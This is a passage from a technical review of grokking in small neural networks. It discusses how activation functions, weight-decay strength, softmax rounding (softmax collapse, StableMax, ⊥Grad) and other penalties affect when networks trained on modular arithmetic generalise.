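An older result for plain MLPs suggests the opposite. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained ReLU networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers to recognise handwritten digits, using the same weight decay for each. The deeper networks took longer both to memorise and to generalise. But to induce grokking, Fan and colleagues had multiplied the usual initial weights by eight in every layer. A ReLU layer with eight times the weights gives roughly eight times the output, so the factor compounds to about 4,000 over 4 layers and 69 billion over 12. The delay may come mainly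 from these large initial outputs rather than from depth itself.

### GELU, ReLU and Tanh

In the activation experiment, Manir and Rupa trained plain four-layer MLPs with GELU, ReLU or Tanh, a smooth function that maps its input to a value between −1 and 1. They used two settings, with SGD and five seeds in each case. The table shows how many seeds grokked within 400,000 steps and the average delay for those that did.

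| Setting | GELU | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.002, learning rate 0.01, width 256 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5; 266,000 | 3 of 5; 242,667 |
| Weight decay 0.0005, learning rate 0.03, width 512 | 5 of 5; 45,600 | 5 of 5; 196,800 | 2 of 5; 188,000 |

GELU went from the worst of the three to the best. At the second setting it grokked 4.3 times as fast as ReLU.

The effect of the activation function depends on the weight decay. At the first setting, with a weight decay of 0.002, the GELU networks never memorised the training data, and replacing GELU with ReLU raised the number of successes from none to two. At the second, with a weight decay of 0.0005, the same change more than quadrupled the delay.

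GELU's change from no successes to five would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and its lead over ReLU at the second setting is also significant (p ≈ 0.02, same t-test as before). But at the first setting, five seeds are too few to distinguish no successes from two or three.

The two settings also differ in width and learning rate. For GELU, runs at width 512 show that raising the weight decay to 0.002 is enough to prevent memorisation. There are no such runs for the other two functions, so ReLU's improvement might come from the extra width. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) found that widening a two-layer ReLU network from 500 to 5,000 units drastically improved its results across a range of weight decays. In the same paper, the ReLU network needed stronger regularisation to grok than a network with a quadratic activation, which was an early sign that the right weight decay depends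 on the activation function.

Manir and Rupa say that ReLU and Tanh are less sensitive than GELU to strong weight decay, but they don't explain why. The reason might be how the functions treat small inputs. Near zero, GELU passes on only about half of its input, so four GELU layers reduce a weak signal to about a sixteenth of its size. Tanh passes on nearly all of a small input, and ReLU passes on positive inputs in full. A GELU network would therefore lose its signal soonest as its weights shrink.

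Manir and Rupa repeated the experiment on multiplication, at width 512 and a weight decay of 0.001. GELU again grokked on all five seeds, after 24,400 steps on average. ReLU also grokked on all five, after an average of 93,200 steps, and Tanh on three, after an average of 102,667. GELU was 3.8 times as fast as ReLU, nearly the same ratio as for addition at a weight decay of 0.0005, where both took about twice as long.

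Elsewhere, the paper gives GELU's advantage as 6.9 times, but that figure compares one ReLU run at a weight decay of 0.0005 with one GELU run at 0.001. At 0.0005, the GELU run took 54,000 steps and the ReLU run took 180,000, a ratio of 3.3. The difference in weight decay therefore accounts for about half of the apparent advantage.

Tanh's poor results at the lower weight decays may have to do with its symmetry. It is an odd function, so flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) reports that networks with the odd functions x³ and x²·sign(x) did not grok modular addition. With x + cx², networks grokked sooner the larger c was. The Fourier solution has to multiply a function of a by a function of b, and squaring their sum gives that product, since (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v². An odd function has no squared term.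 Tanh networks can get around this with biases, the constants added before the function is applied, which may be why some of them grok anyway.

Manir and Rupa also argue that the activation function changes only how fast a network reaches its solution, because their GELU and ReLU embeddings were about equally concentrated in a few frequencies. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found a finer difference. In ReLU MLPs with one hidden layer, the input weights followed square waves, which jump between two levels, instead of the smooth cosines known from earlier work. In hand-built networks, square waves gave higher accuracy than cosines with ReLU but lower accuracy with a squaring function. The phases (the horizontal shifts of the waves) still added up as they do with cosines, so the networks probably use a similar method with differently shaped waves.

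Manir and Rupa searched for the best weight decay only with GELU, so it is still unknown which activation function would grok fastest if each had its own best value. That value may differ between functions, since ReLU grokked on some seeds at a weight decay where GELU could not memorise.

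## How does the strength of weight decay change grokking?

Stronger weight decay makes a network grok sooner, often in close proportion, until it is too strong for the network to fit its training data. Manir and Rupa call weight decay the dominant factor in grokking and describe a narrow "Goldilocks" range outside which networks don't grok. Their experiments support the dominance of weight decay better than they support the narrow range.

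### The two sweeps

The sweeps are the tuning runs for their comparison of the two networks. Each value of λ has three seeds, and each run lasts up to 400,000 steps.

| MLP with SGD, λ | Seeds that grokked | Mean delay ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 (all memorised) | none |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 ± 36,056 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 ± 7,572 |
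| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 ± 5,033 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 (none memorised) | none |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 (none memorised) | none |

| Transformer with AdamW, λ | Seeds that grokked | Mean delay ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 3 | none |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 ± 141,454 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 ± 17,010 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 ± 12,166 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 ± 42,771 |
| 5.0 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 ± 10,583 |

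The MLP's delay is nearly proportional to 1/λ, since multiplying λ by the delay gives 19, 22, 23 and 25 for the four settings that grokked. At λ = 0.00001, this predicts a delay of about 2.2 million steps, more than five times the training budget. At 0.00005, it predicts about 440,000 steps, just over the budget, so it isn't surprising that one seed in three grokked in time. The lower end of the "Goldilocks" range therefore probably reflects when training stopped, and longer runs would move it down.

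Weight decay can be too strong for the network to memorise the training data. At λ = 0.002, twice the best value, no seed reached 99% training accuracy. Manir and Rupa counted these runs as failures after only 60,000 steps, but the MLPs that did memorise usually needed about 2,000, and the 256-unit version of the network failed at this λ even with the full 400,000 steps.

In the Transformer sweep, all three seeds grokked at every λ tested from 0.1 to 5.0, which doesn't support a narrow range. The sweep ended before it reached a value that was too strong. As λ increases, the delay falls, rises and falls again, but the low delay at 5.0 was probably luck, since it disappeared when Manir and Rupa ran five seeds. The simplest reading is that the delay drops steeply between 0.1 and 0.5 and changes little after that. Here too, the model may have failed to grok at 0.01 because training was too short,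 since a 1/λ pattern starting from the delay at 0.1 would put the delay at about two million steps.

### Why the delay follows 1/λ

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the pattern for models whose output is a linear function of their weights. Once such a model has fitted its training data, many changes to the weights leave every training prediction as it was. The loss can't push the weights in those directions, so weight decay is the only force acting there. If q₀ is the size of the weights' component in such a direction, and decay multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at every step, then after k steps

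q ≈ q₀·e^(−ηλk)

Some of these directions do affect predictions on unseen examples, and the error they cause disappears only as q shrinks. The time it takes to shrink to some small size ε is

k ≈ ln(q₀/ε) / (ηλ)

Halving either the learning rate or λ therefore doubles the wait. The starting size matters much less, because it appears only inside a logarithm.

Kim then tested the law on a two-layer MLP that added numbers modulo 17, using 27 combinations of learning rate, λ and momentum. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy in time, the number of steps was almost exactly proportional to the prediction (a slope of 1.01 on a logarithmic plot). All the runs used the same seed and initial weights five times the usual size. The explanation for the law fit this network less well than the law itself. Kim tracked the directions in which, shortly after memorisation, changing the weights did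 not affect the training loss. The weights shrank along these directions several times more slowly than the test loss fell. The network was evidently still changing its features, which the linear theory leaves out.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* allows for changing features. It shows that, under a squared loss, weight decay keeps a network's outputs slightly short of their targets even after its training accuracy reaches 100%. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the share of each pattern in the targets that remains as error is

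2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where Λ measures how easily the network can change its output along that pattern, and λ is suitably normalised. Patterns that the current features represent poorly have a small Λ and keep a large error. That error goes on strengthening the features that addition requires, while weight decay shrinks them. Both effects are proportional to λ in this theory, so the whole process again runs at a speed set by ηλ.

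The same paper tests the prediction on its 7,560 MLPs and on 1,890 one-block Transformers, all trained on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and weight decays. In both architectures, the time until test accuracy rose was proportional to 1/(ηλ). This is good evidence that regularisation and the learning rate control the timing in the same way in both. It is weaker evidence about whether architecture affects speed, because both could follow this relationship while one takes several times as long as the other at the same settings.

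Other papers also link stronger weight decay to earlier grokking. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) derives a 1/λ law differently, with weight decay acting as the learning rate for new features. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks that learned two tasks at once took about 98,000 steps to grok at λ = 0.1 and 28,000 to 45,000 steps at λ = 0.2 to 0.3. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports that stronger decay tended to bring earlier grokking in 20 Transformer runs. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a tenfold change in the learning rate under AdamW, with λ fixed, changed the time to grokking sevenfold.

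### Does a Transformer need 5,000 times more weight decay?

The best λ was 5.0 for the Transformer and 0.001 for the MLP, so Manir and Rupa conclude that the Transformer needs weight decay 5,000 times as strong. They attribute this difference to AdamW, but λ has different effects under the two update rules, so the decay rate per step is a better unit for comparison.

Under AdamW, weight decay shrinks the weights at a rate equal to the learning rate times λ, or 0.001 × 5.0 = 0.005. Under SGD, the same product is 0.03 × 0.001 = 0.00003, but momentum of 0.9 multiplies it by 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, giving about 0.0003. Kim proved this relation for linear models with weak decay and checked it numerically with momentum of 0.95, where the formula gives a factor of 20. In this check, decay included in the gradient shrank the weights about 21 times as fast as decay applied separately.

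The Transformer's weights therefore decayed about 17 times as fast as the MLP's, not 5,000 times. With no gradient opposing the decay, the Transformer's weights would halve in about 140 steps and the MLP's in about 2,300. The ratio of 17 depends on taking λ = 5.0 as the Transformer's best value. At λ = 1.0, which gave the same five-seed average, the ratio is about 3, and at λ = 0.5 it is less than 2.

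The sweeps can also be compared at equal decay rates. For the MLP, the delay multiplied by the decay rate is between 6 and 8 at every λ where the network grokked. For the Transformer, it is about 20 at λ = 0.1 and 18 at 0.5. At the same decay rate, the Transformer's delay would be two to three times as long as the MLP's, a larger ratio than the 1.90 that Manir and Rupa found with tuned values. This estimate is rough because the Transformer's delays at 0.1 are scattered, and the difference in optimiser could account for the whole gap.

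Too much weight decay stops a network from memorising because the loss gradient can't balance the decay. Under SGD, the balance point depends on λ and not on the learning rate, so the decay rate doesn't explain this failure. Keeping a weight at 0.1 with λ = 0.001 takes a steady loss gradient of 0.0001. With λ = 5.0 it takes 0.5, which is far more than the loss can supply once the network has nearly fitted its data.

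Under AdamW, the point where weight decay balances the gradient also doesn't depend on the learning rate, but λθ is balanced against the rescaled gradient. Rescaling brings a gradient with a consistent sign close to 1 or −1, however small it was. Keeping a weight at 0.1 with λ = 5.0 takes a rescaled gradient of 0.5, which even a tiny gradient can provide if it is steady. This is why λ = 5.0 is usable under AdamW but would be far too strong under SGD.

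The grid of MLPs in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* shows both limits on weight decay (λ). Where weight decay is weak, the border between memorising and grokking follows a constant value of ηλ, so a higher learning rate (η) can make up for a lower λ. The theory also predicts that the upper limit, above which a network can't fit its training data, depends almost entirely on λ. More steps or a higher learning rate can therefore reduce the minimum λ needed for grokking, as long as training stays stable, but should do little to raise the maximum.

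The upper limit on weight decay also varies with the task. *NeuralGrok* includes runs with Grokfast, a method that speeds up grokking by amplifying slowly changing gradients. A weight decay of 0.01 made those runs faster on a + b modulo 97 but prevented learning within the budget on ac + bd − e modulo 7. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also finds an upper limit in theory. In the models it analyses, grokking doesn't require weight decay, but too much of it keeps the model from reaching the target accuracy.

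### Two Transformers that seem to disagree

The clearest upper limit on weight decay for a Transformer comes from a very small one. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a language model with 11,856 parameters, already pretrained on a little English text, on 80 of the 100 possible sums in addition modulo 10. Ootani counted a run as grokked if its accuracy on the other 20 ever reached 70%.

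| λ (AdamW) | Seeds that grokked | Mean best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

The paper reports ten seeds per setting, which can't produce a 27% success rate. That figure matches the 81 successes in 300 runs from a larger experiment in the same paper at the same λ. If the other rates come from ten seeds each, the rise from two successes to nine would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and the fall from nine to none is even less likely to be chance.

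The results at λ = 0 and 0.01 are similar because decay at 0.01 is slow. With a learning rate of 0.003, decay alone would shrink the weights by only 20% over a run of at most about 7,500 steps. At 0.1, it would shrink them by 90%. At 1.0, it would halve them every 230 steps, and the network learned almost nothing. Its accuracy was 2%, well below the 10% expected from guessing digits, so it probably hadn't even learned that the answer is a digit.

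Test accuracy rose shortly after training accuracy in these runs, so the results are more informative about whether the network generalises than about how long the delay lasts. The right λ for one Transformer can also be far too strong for another. Manir and Rupa's Transformer, which had 512 units per layer to Ootani's 16, grokked reliably at λ = 1.0. Width could plausibly explain this, since a narrow network needs larger individual weights to produce equally confident outputs, but the learning rate, batch size and pretraining also differed.

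An older result appears to contradict this pattern. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that less weight decay makes grokking slower, but the step counts they gave in the same sentence rise with weight decay: about 3,000 at λ = 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at 1.0, and 20,000 at 3.0.

The first and last numbers were most likely swapped, so anyone citing them as printed would get the effect backwards. The main text and a figure caption both state that weaker decay is slower, and exchanging the two numbers makes the times fall from 20,000 to 3,000 steps as λ rises. That is close to a 1/λ law, which would predict about 3,300 steps at λ = 3.0 from 10,000 at λ = 1.0. It also agrees with the later experiments of Truong, Truong and colleagues.

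Nanda and colleagues also found that a λ of 1 can be too weak. Their Transformer grokked addition modulo 113 at that value, but with a modulus of 53 it did not generalise until they raised λ to 5. They suspected that the smaller addition table was easier to memorise, so it took stronger weight decay to favour the general solution.

### Short pulses of weight decay

Each run in a sweep uses a different λ from the first step, so λ can affect how the network memorises, which solution it approaches and how fast it gets there. The final delay combines these effects. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) isolated the effect of weight decay at particular moments by changing it briefly mid-training.

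They used three tasks: deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even, sparse parity, and addition modulo 67. All the networks were MLPs trained with AdamW on the full training set at every step. For each run, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train the network normally and record when its test accuracy reaches a threshold such as 90%.
2. From the moment training accuracy reaches 100%, save the complete state of training every 25 steps. This includes the weights, AdamW's running averages and the state of the random-number generator.
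3. Make ten copies of each saved state. Raise λ in five of them by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25, and lower it by the same amounts in the other five.
4. After 500 steps, return λ to its original value and continue training.
5. Compare the time at which each copy reaches the threshold with the time in the original run.

The 70 original runs gave 23,926 starting points and 239,260 branches. The pulses were mild, since the normal λ was between 1.5 and 5.0. Without an opposing gradient, even the largest would shrink the weights only about 12% more or less than usual.

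Early pulses changed the timing of grokking, but not consistently. A larger increase in λ could bring it forward or delay it. With pulses applied later in training, larger increases in λ made the network grok sooner, and larger decreases delayed grokking more. In one run on the odd-or-even task, this pattern appeared around step 5,000 to 5,500, while accuracy on unseen examples was still at chance and about 4,000 steps before it reached 90%.

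This is stronger causal evidence than a sweep because the copies share their entire history up to the pulse, so differences in initial weights, data or memorisation can't explain why one groks before another. The order in which they grok also points to weight decay in particular, because a shift in timing that grows steadily with the dose and reverses when the dose changes sign is hard to explain in any other way. A shift alone would prove little, since almost any small disturbance could cause one, as the early pulses show.

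Lin and Wang also asked whether the pulses led to different solutions. They took the weights of each branch and its original when each first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured the test loss at 51 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them. A bump in the loss means the line passes through worse networks. On the odd-or-even task, the bump was large for early pulses and almost zero for late ones, but the ordered effect on timing remained. So late in the plateau, weight decay mainly affected when the network generalised and had little influence on which solution it reached.

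Lin and Wang found a similar effect with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. They applied similar pulses of it to a separate network that learned addition modulo 97. Raising the penalty sped up grokking and lowering it slowed grokking down, although the effects were clearly ordered by dose only closer to the jump.

The evidence is narrower than the large number of branches suggests, because branches from the same run aren't independent. Lin and Wang also selected many of the runs for their long plateaus and sharp jumps. On the odd-or-even task, 105 of 1,000 runs qualified and they used the first 30. On sparse parity, 24 of 508 qualified and they used them all. But selection can't explain the main result, because they used all 16 seeds for modular addition and found the same ordering. The pulse experiments show what weight decay does in MLPs, but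 none of the three networks had attention, so they don't show whether a Transformer would respond as strongly.

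## Can grokking happen without weight decay?

Networks can grok without weight decay. The best-known example of grokking, Power and colleagues' run on division modulo 97, used none. Weight decay came to look essential because, in the usual experiments, a network without it memorises the training data but fails to generalise. That failure may have less to do with regularisation than with how computers round numbers.

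### The case for necessity

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues argued that grokking needs both limited data and some form of regularisation. Without weight decay (λ = 0), their one-layer Transformer memorised its training pairs and never generalised. They also removed Fourier waves from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. In a run with weight decay, this drop in performance grows long before test accuracy rises, because the network comes to rely on the Fourier solution, which generalises. Without weight decay the drop didn't grow, so the network had apparently not begun to build that solution.

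That is better evidence than a flat test curve, but they show only one such run. Their standard runs also lasted only 40,000 steps, while the division run took nearly a million.

The same experiments showed that other methods could replace weight decay. One was dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. With a dropout rate of 20% or 50% and no weight decay, the Transformer grokked on all three seeds. The paper therefore claimed that grokking needs some kind of regularisation, but not necessarily weight decay.

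### A proof for a simple model

In the same year, Gromov (2023) and Kumar and colleagues (2023) reported counterexamples to the broader claim. Their shallow networks, trained on squared error (the squared distance between each output and its target), grokked without any regularisation.

In October 2026, *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* added a theorem. Its task is to tell apart two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one core feature x₁, which equals the label times a small number ε, and d nuisance features z, which are pure noise. The model's output is

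f(x) = u·v·x₁ + w·z

and training adjusts u, v and the list of weights w. A model that generalises relies on the core feature. A model that memorises uses accidental correlations between the noise and the training labels.

The theorem assumes squared error, infinitely small training steps, and equal, non-zero starting values for u and v. It also assumes that the number of examples n exceeds d, and that ε is small compared with ρ = (n − d)/n. As n grows, the model then reaches high training accuracy in a time that stays constant, but the wait for high test accuracy grows without limit. With λ = 0 and d a fixed fraction of n, the wait is about

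T ≈ (1 / 2ερ) · ln[(1 − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − δ))]

where θ₀ is the core feature's initial contribution to the output (1 would be a perfect fit) and δ is the contribution it needs for the target test accuracy. With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, the first factor is 500. A target of 95% needs δ ≈ 0.83, so if θ₀ is 0.01, the wait is about 3,100 units of training time. In simulations with these values of n, d and ε, the model always ended with perfect test accuracy.

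The delay is long because the core feature's contribution grows at a rate proportional to ε and to its own current size, and both are small. In this model, weight decay lengthens the delay. At ε = 0.01, weight decay of λ = 0.001 is enough to keep test accuracy below 95% permanently.

The theorem depends on the assumption that there are more examples (n) than nuisance features (d). With more nuisance features than examples, the model can fit every label using noise alone. No training error is then left for it to learn the core feature from, so test accuracy stays at chance. The theorem refutes the claim that grokking always needs weight decay, but it does not show that a Transformer will grok modular addition at λ = 0, because real networks can usually memorise their whole training set.

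Most grokking experiments use cross-entropy instead of squared error. In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so a network that has memorised its training data would still have something to learn from. Computers round numbers, however, so the computed loss can reach zero.

### How rounding can stop a network from learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced the usual failure at λ = 0 to rounding errors in the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. If z_c is the score for answer c, its probability is

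p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p_y, where y is the correct answer.

Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower this loss by making all its scores larger. If there are two possible answers and the right one's score leads by 5, the loss is about 0.0067. Doubling both scores cuts it to about 0.000045, although the prediction stays the same. Larger weights produce larger scores, so training can lower the loss just by scaling up the weights. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation the updates pointed largely in the direction that does this, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would mean the same direction).

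The scores keep growing until rounding affects the loss. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers have 24 binary digits of precision, so adding anything much smaller than 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. When the correct answer's score exceeds all the others by more than about 16, their terms disappear from the softmax's sum in the same way. The correct answer's computed probability, p_y, is then exactly 1, so the loss is exactly 0, and so is the gradient for its score, p_y − 1. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

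Softmax collapse needn't stop all learning, because the wrong answers' scores still receive tiny gradients. To test whether losing the correct answers' gradients was enough to stop generalisation, Prieto and colleagues cut off those gradients from step 6,000 in a run that would normally have generalised, and test accuracy stopped improving.

Their main experiments trained MLPs with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, using AdamW without weight decay. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise, then stalled when collapse began. Calculating the softmax with 64-bit numbers delayed collapse and let test accuracy rise further, while 16-bit numbers made collapse happen sooner. When only 40% of the addition table was used for training, collapse happened before test accuracy had improved at all, even with 64-bit numbers. This is consistent with the idea that higher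 precision only delays collapse, since 64-bit numbers raise the critical lead from about 16 to about 36.

The comparison between number formats is the cleanest evidence for the rounding explanation, because the network, the data and the loss function stay the same. It may also help explain why Power and colleagues' division run succeeded without weight decay while Nanda and colleagues' Transformer failed. The division run trained on 50% of its table and the Transformer on only 30%, although the tasks and networks also differed.

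### Two remedies

Prieto and colleagues' first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

For scores of 16 and −16, the two exponentials differ by a factor of about 80 trillion, but the two values of s differ by a factor of only 289. The small terms therefore aren't lost in the sum. With StableMax and no weight decay, MLPs grokked on three standard tasks, including addition when trained on 40% of the table. Their weights grew substantially as they grokked, so grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink.

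The second remedy, ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad"), changes the optimiser. It removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights:

θ ← θ − η[∇L − ((θ·∇L)/(θ·θ)) θ]

⊥Grad stops the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its weights. A Transformer trained with ⊥Grad on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On addition, an MLP generalised sooner with ⊥Grad than with the best weight decay tested, and its training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time.

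Prieto and colleagues tried several other changes as well, all without weight decay:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| 64-bit softmax | later collapse, no grokking with 40% of the table |
| Dividing the scores by 100,000 | later collapse |
| Label smoothing (targets slightly below full certainty) | no collapse, but only partial generalisation |
| Penalty on the size of the scores | grokking |
| StableMax | grokking |
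| ⊥Grad | generalisation with almost no delay |

⊥Grad is weak evidence that grokking can happen without regularisation. With plain gradient descent, a small step at right angles to the weights hardly changes their norm, so the method keeps the norm nearly fixed, which one could reasonably call a form of regularisation.

StableMax doesn't have this problem, but it changes the loss function as well as the rounding, giving larger gradients for examples that the network already gets right. When StableMax replaced softmax in the loss for GPT-2 small, an early language model, the right word was among the model's top five guesses 51.9% of the time, down from 60.5%. StableMax's success on modular addition may therefore come partly from the new loss, not only from the absence of collapse.

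If Prieto and colleagues are right, weight decay helps in a different way from the one Nanda and colleagues described. It shrinks the weights along the same direction in which the loss makes them grow. The loss has the stronger effect at first, but once the two balance, scaling up the weights no longer helps, and the remaining updates make other changes, including useful ones. In this account, weight decay removes an obstacle to generalisation, whereas in the earlier one it favours the general solution because that solution needs smaller weights. Both accounts could be true. Removing the obstacle could explain why runs at λ = 0 fail, and favouring smaller weights could explain why the delay is so often proportional to 1/λ when λ is above zero.

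### Penalties on other properties

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, but Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) found that other penalties also produce grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, an MLP trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 grokked with either an L1 or a nuclear norm penalty in place of weight decay. The L1 penalty favours solutions where most weights are zero. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and penalising it favours low-rank matrices, which are built from only a few independent patterns. With both penalties, a weaker penalty meant a longer delay.

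They also proved a general version of the 1/(ηλ) law. Suppose gradient descent can fit the training data without moving far from its starting point, and the learning rate α and the penalty strength β are small. As with weight decay, the penalty has little influence until the network has fitted the data. It then moves the weights towards the lowest-penalty solution that fits the data, over a number of steps proportional to 1/(αβ). The network generalises at the end only if that solution also works on unseen data.

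A small example shows why this last condition matters. Notsawo and colleagues trained a linear model to recover 100 unknown numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 weighted sums. With a learning rate of 0.1, an L1 penalty of 0.00001 and no weight decay, the model soon matched the 30 sums almost perfectly but found the right numbers only much later. With weight decay alone, it never found them, because weight decay shrinks all the numbers without setting most of them to zero, so the model fits the 30 sums with the wrong numbers.

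Nanda and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on their Transformer, and none of the runs grokked. Prieto and colleagues suggest that such a penalty can be too weak. It pulls on every weight equally, while the growth they describe is fastest for the largest weights. But the penalty may have been too strong. Nanda and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 10 and 100. If they summed the absolute values of the weights, the pull on each weight was at least 1, which is probably far more than the loss gradient. The theorem applies only to small penalties, so this failure doesn't contradict it.

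### Is depth architecture or regularisation?

Notsawo and colleagues also report that their one-layer linear models needed an explicit penalty to reach the sparse or low-rank solution, while deeper linear networks could reach it without one. Adding layers could create a grokking delay or remove one.

A stack of linear layers can't compute anything that a single linear layer can't, so the extra layers matter only because they change how training proceeds. Suppose that a model replaces a single weight θ with a product uv, where u and v start out equal. With infinitely small steps, the two versions change as follows:

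single weight: dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ

product of two: dθ/dt = −2θ · ∂L/∂θ

In the second version, a weight of 0.1 responds to the same gradient ten times as fast as a weight of 0.01. If all the weights start small, the few that matter most can grow large before the others have changed much. Gradient descent then tends to find a sparse solution even though nothing in the loss rewards sparsity. Researchers call such a tendency implicit regularisation.

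Depth also changes the effect of an explicit penalty, so the same λ regularises a deeper network differently. When θ = uv, a weight decay term of (λ/2)(u² + v²) is never less than λ|θ|, because u² + v² is never less than 2|uv|. As *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* notes, weight decay on the two factors therefore acts as an L1 penalty on their product.

Depth acts as a regulariser here, so Notsawo and colleagues' result could be attributed to either regularisation or architecture. Classifying causes by what the experimenter changes is more useful than classifying them by their effect, because if every architectural change that steers training towards simpler solutions counted as regularisation, no experiment could show that architecture matters. Adding a layer changes the architecture, so the result is evidence that architecture can decide whether a network generalises, at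 least for linear networks and tasks with sparse or low-rank solutions.

The benefit of depth may not extend much further. Prieto and colleagues found that, among nonlinear networks trained with squared error and no regularisation, those with one hidden layer generalised and deeper ones didn't. Depth seems to help only when the bias it creates suits the task.

### From fixed features to learned ones

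Kumar and colleagues explained grokking that occurs without weight decay as a shift from "lazy" to "rich" training. In lazy training, the weights barely move from their starting values. The network's features, meaning the intermediate quantities it computes from the input, stay nearly fixed, and training mostly changes how they are combined. That can be enough to fit the training data. If the initial features suit the task badly, the network generalises only later, in rich training, when larger changes to the weights produce better features.

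Kumar and colleagues tested this idea by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. With α = 10, the weights need to move only about a tenth as far to change the output by a given amount, so a larger α should make training lazier and the delay longer.

Changing α also changes the size of the training steps. Under squared error, the gradient of the loss for one example is

α(αf − y) · ∂f/∂θ

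where f is the unscaled output and y the target. One factor of α comes from the multiplication itself and another from the error, so the gradient grows roughly as α². Kumar and colleagues therefore divided the learning rate by α² to keep the steps comparable.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that this correction is right for SGD with squared error but wrong for AdamW with cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, the error is a difference between probabilities and can't grow with α, so the gradient grows roughly as α. AdamW's rescaling then cancels that factor. For α = 10, the effects are roughly these:

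| | SGD, squared error | AdamW, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100 times as large | 10 times as large |
| Step at the original learning rate | 100 times as large | unchanged |
| Step after dividing the learning rate by 100 | unchanged | 100 times smaller |

The correction also weakens AdamW's weight decay, because PyTorch multiplies λ by the learning rate. At α = 10, the decay rate per step falls by a factor of 100. If the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), this alone would make the delay 100 times as long, even if the network had not become lazier.

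Singh and colleagues ran both versions on a one-layer Transformer learning addition modulo 113. When they divided the learning rate by α², a larger α slowed grokking, as the lazy-to-rich account predicts. When they held the learning rate at 0.001, a larger α sped it up. They attribute the reversal to the softmax, where multiplying the scores by α makes the probabilities more extreme.

Singh and colleagues also tracked the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of independent directions they use. The rank changed throughout training, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the network was learning features all along. This counts against a strict version of the account, in which the features don't change at all early in training. It is weaker evidence against a looser version, in which the features may change early but the network doesn't need those changes to memorise its data.

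The criticism doesn't affect experiments that use squared error and SGD, and Singh and colleagues limit their conclusions to Transformers learning modular addition with adaptive optimisers. Prieto and colleagues found another limit to the lazy-to-rich account. In shallow networks with squared error, α controlled how long generalisation took. Without regularisation, no value of α that they tried produced grokking in deeper networks or with cross-entropy. Lazy training may explain why networks that would generalise anyway do so late, but it doesn't explain why other networks never generalise.

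### Which claim survives

Grokking can happen without weight decay, which is only one of several pressures that can produce it. But with cross-entropy, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and a small training set, a network usually needs something to stop its scores from growing unchecked in order to grok, and weight decay is the most common choice.

No such pressure is enough without suitable data. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer Transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. The network grokked when the table was split at random. When (a, b) and (b, a) were always placed in the same set, either training or test, test accuracy stayed low on all ten seeds, even though the network, optimiser settings and number of training pairs were unchanged. A random half of the table includes about 75% of the distinct sums in at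 least one order, but the paired split includes only 50%, so the network had less to learn from.

In the experiments at λ = 0, the results also depended on changes that are not regularisation, optimisation or architecture. Using StableMax, which changes the loss function, determined whether an MLP grokked. Using a 64-bit softmax, which changes only the arithmetic, affected how far the MLP generalised before learning stopped.

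## What does the optimiser change when the network stays the same?

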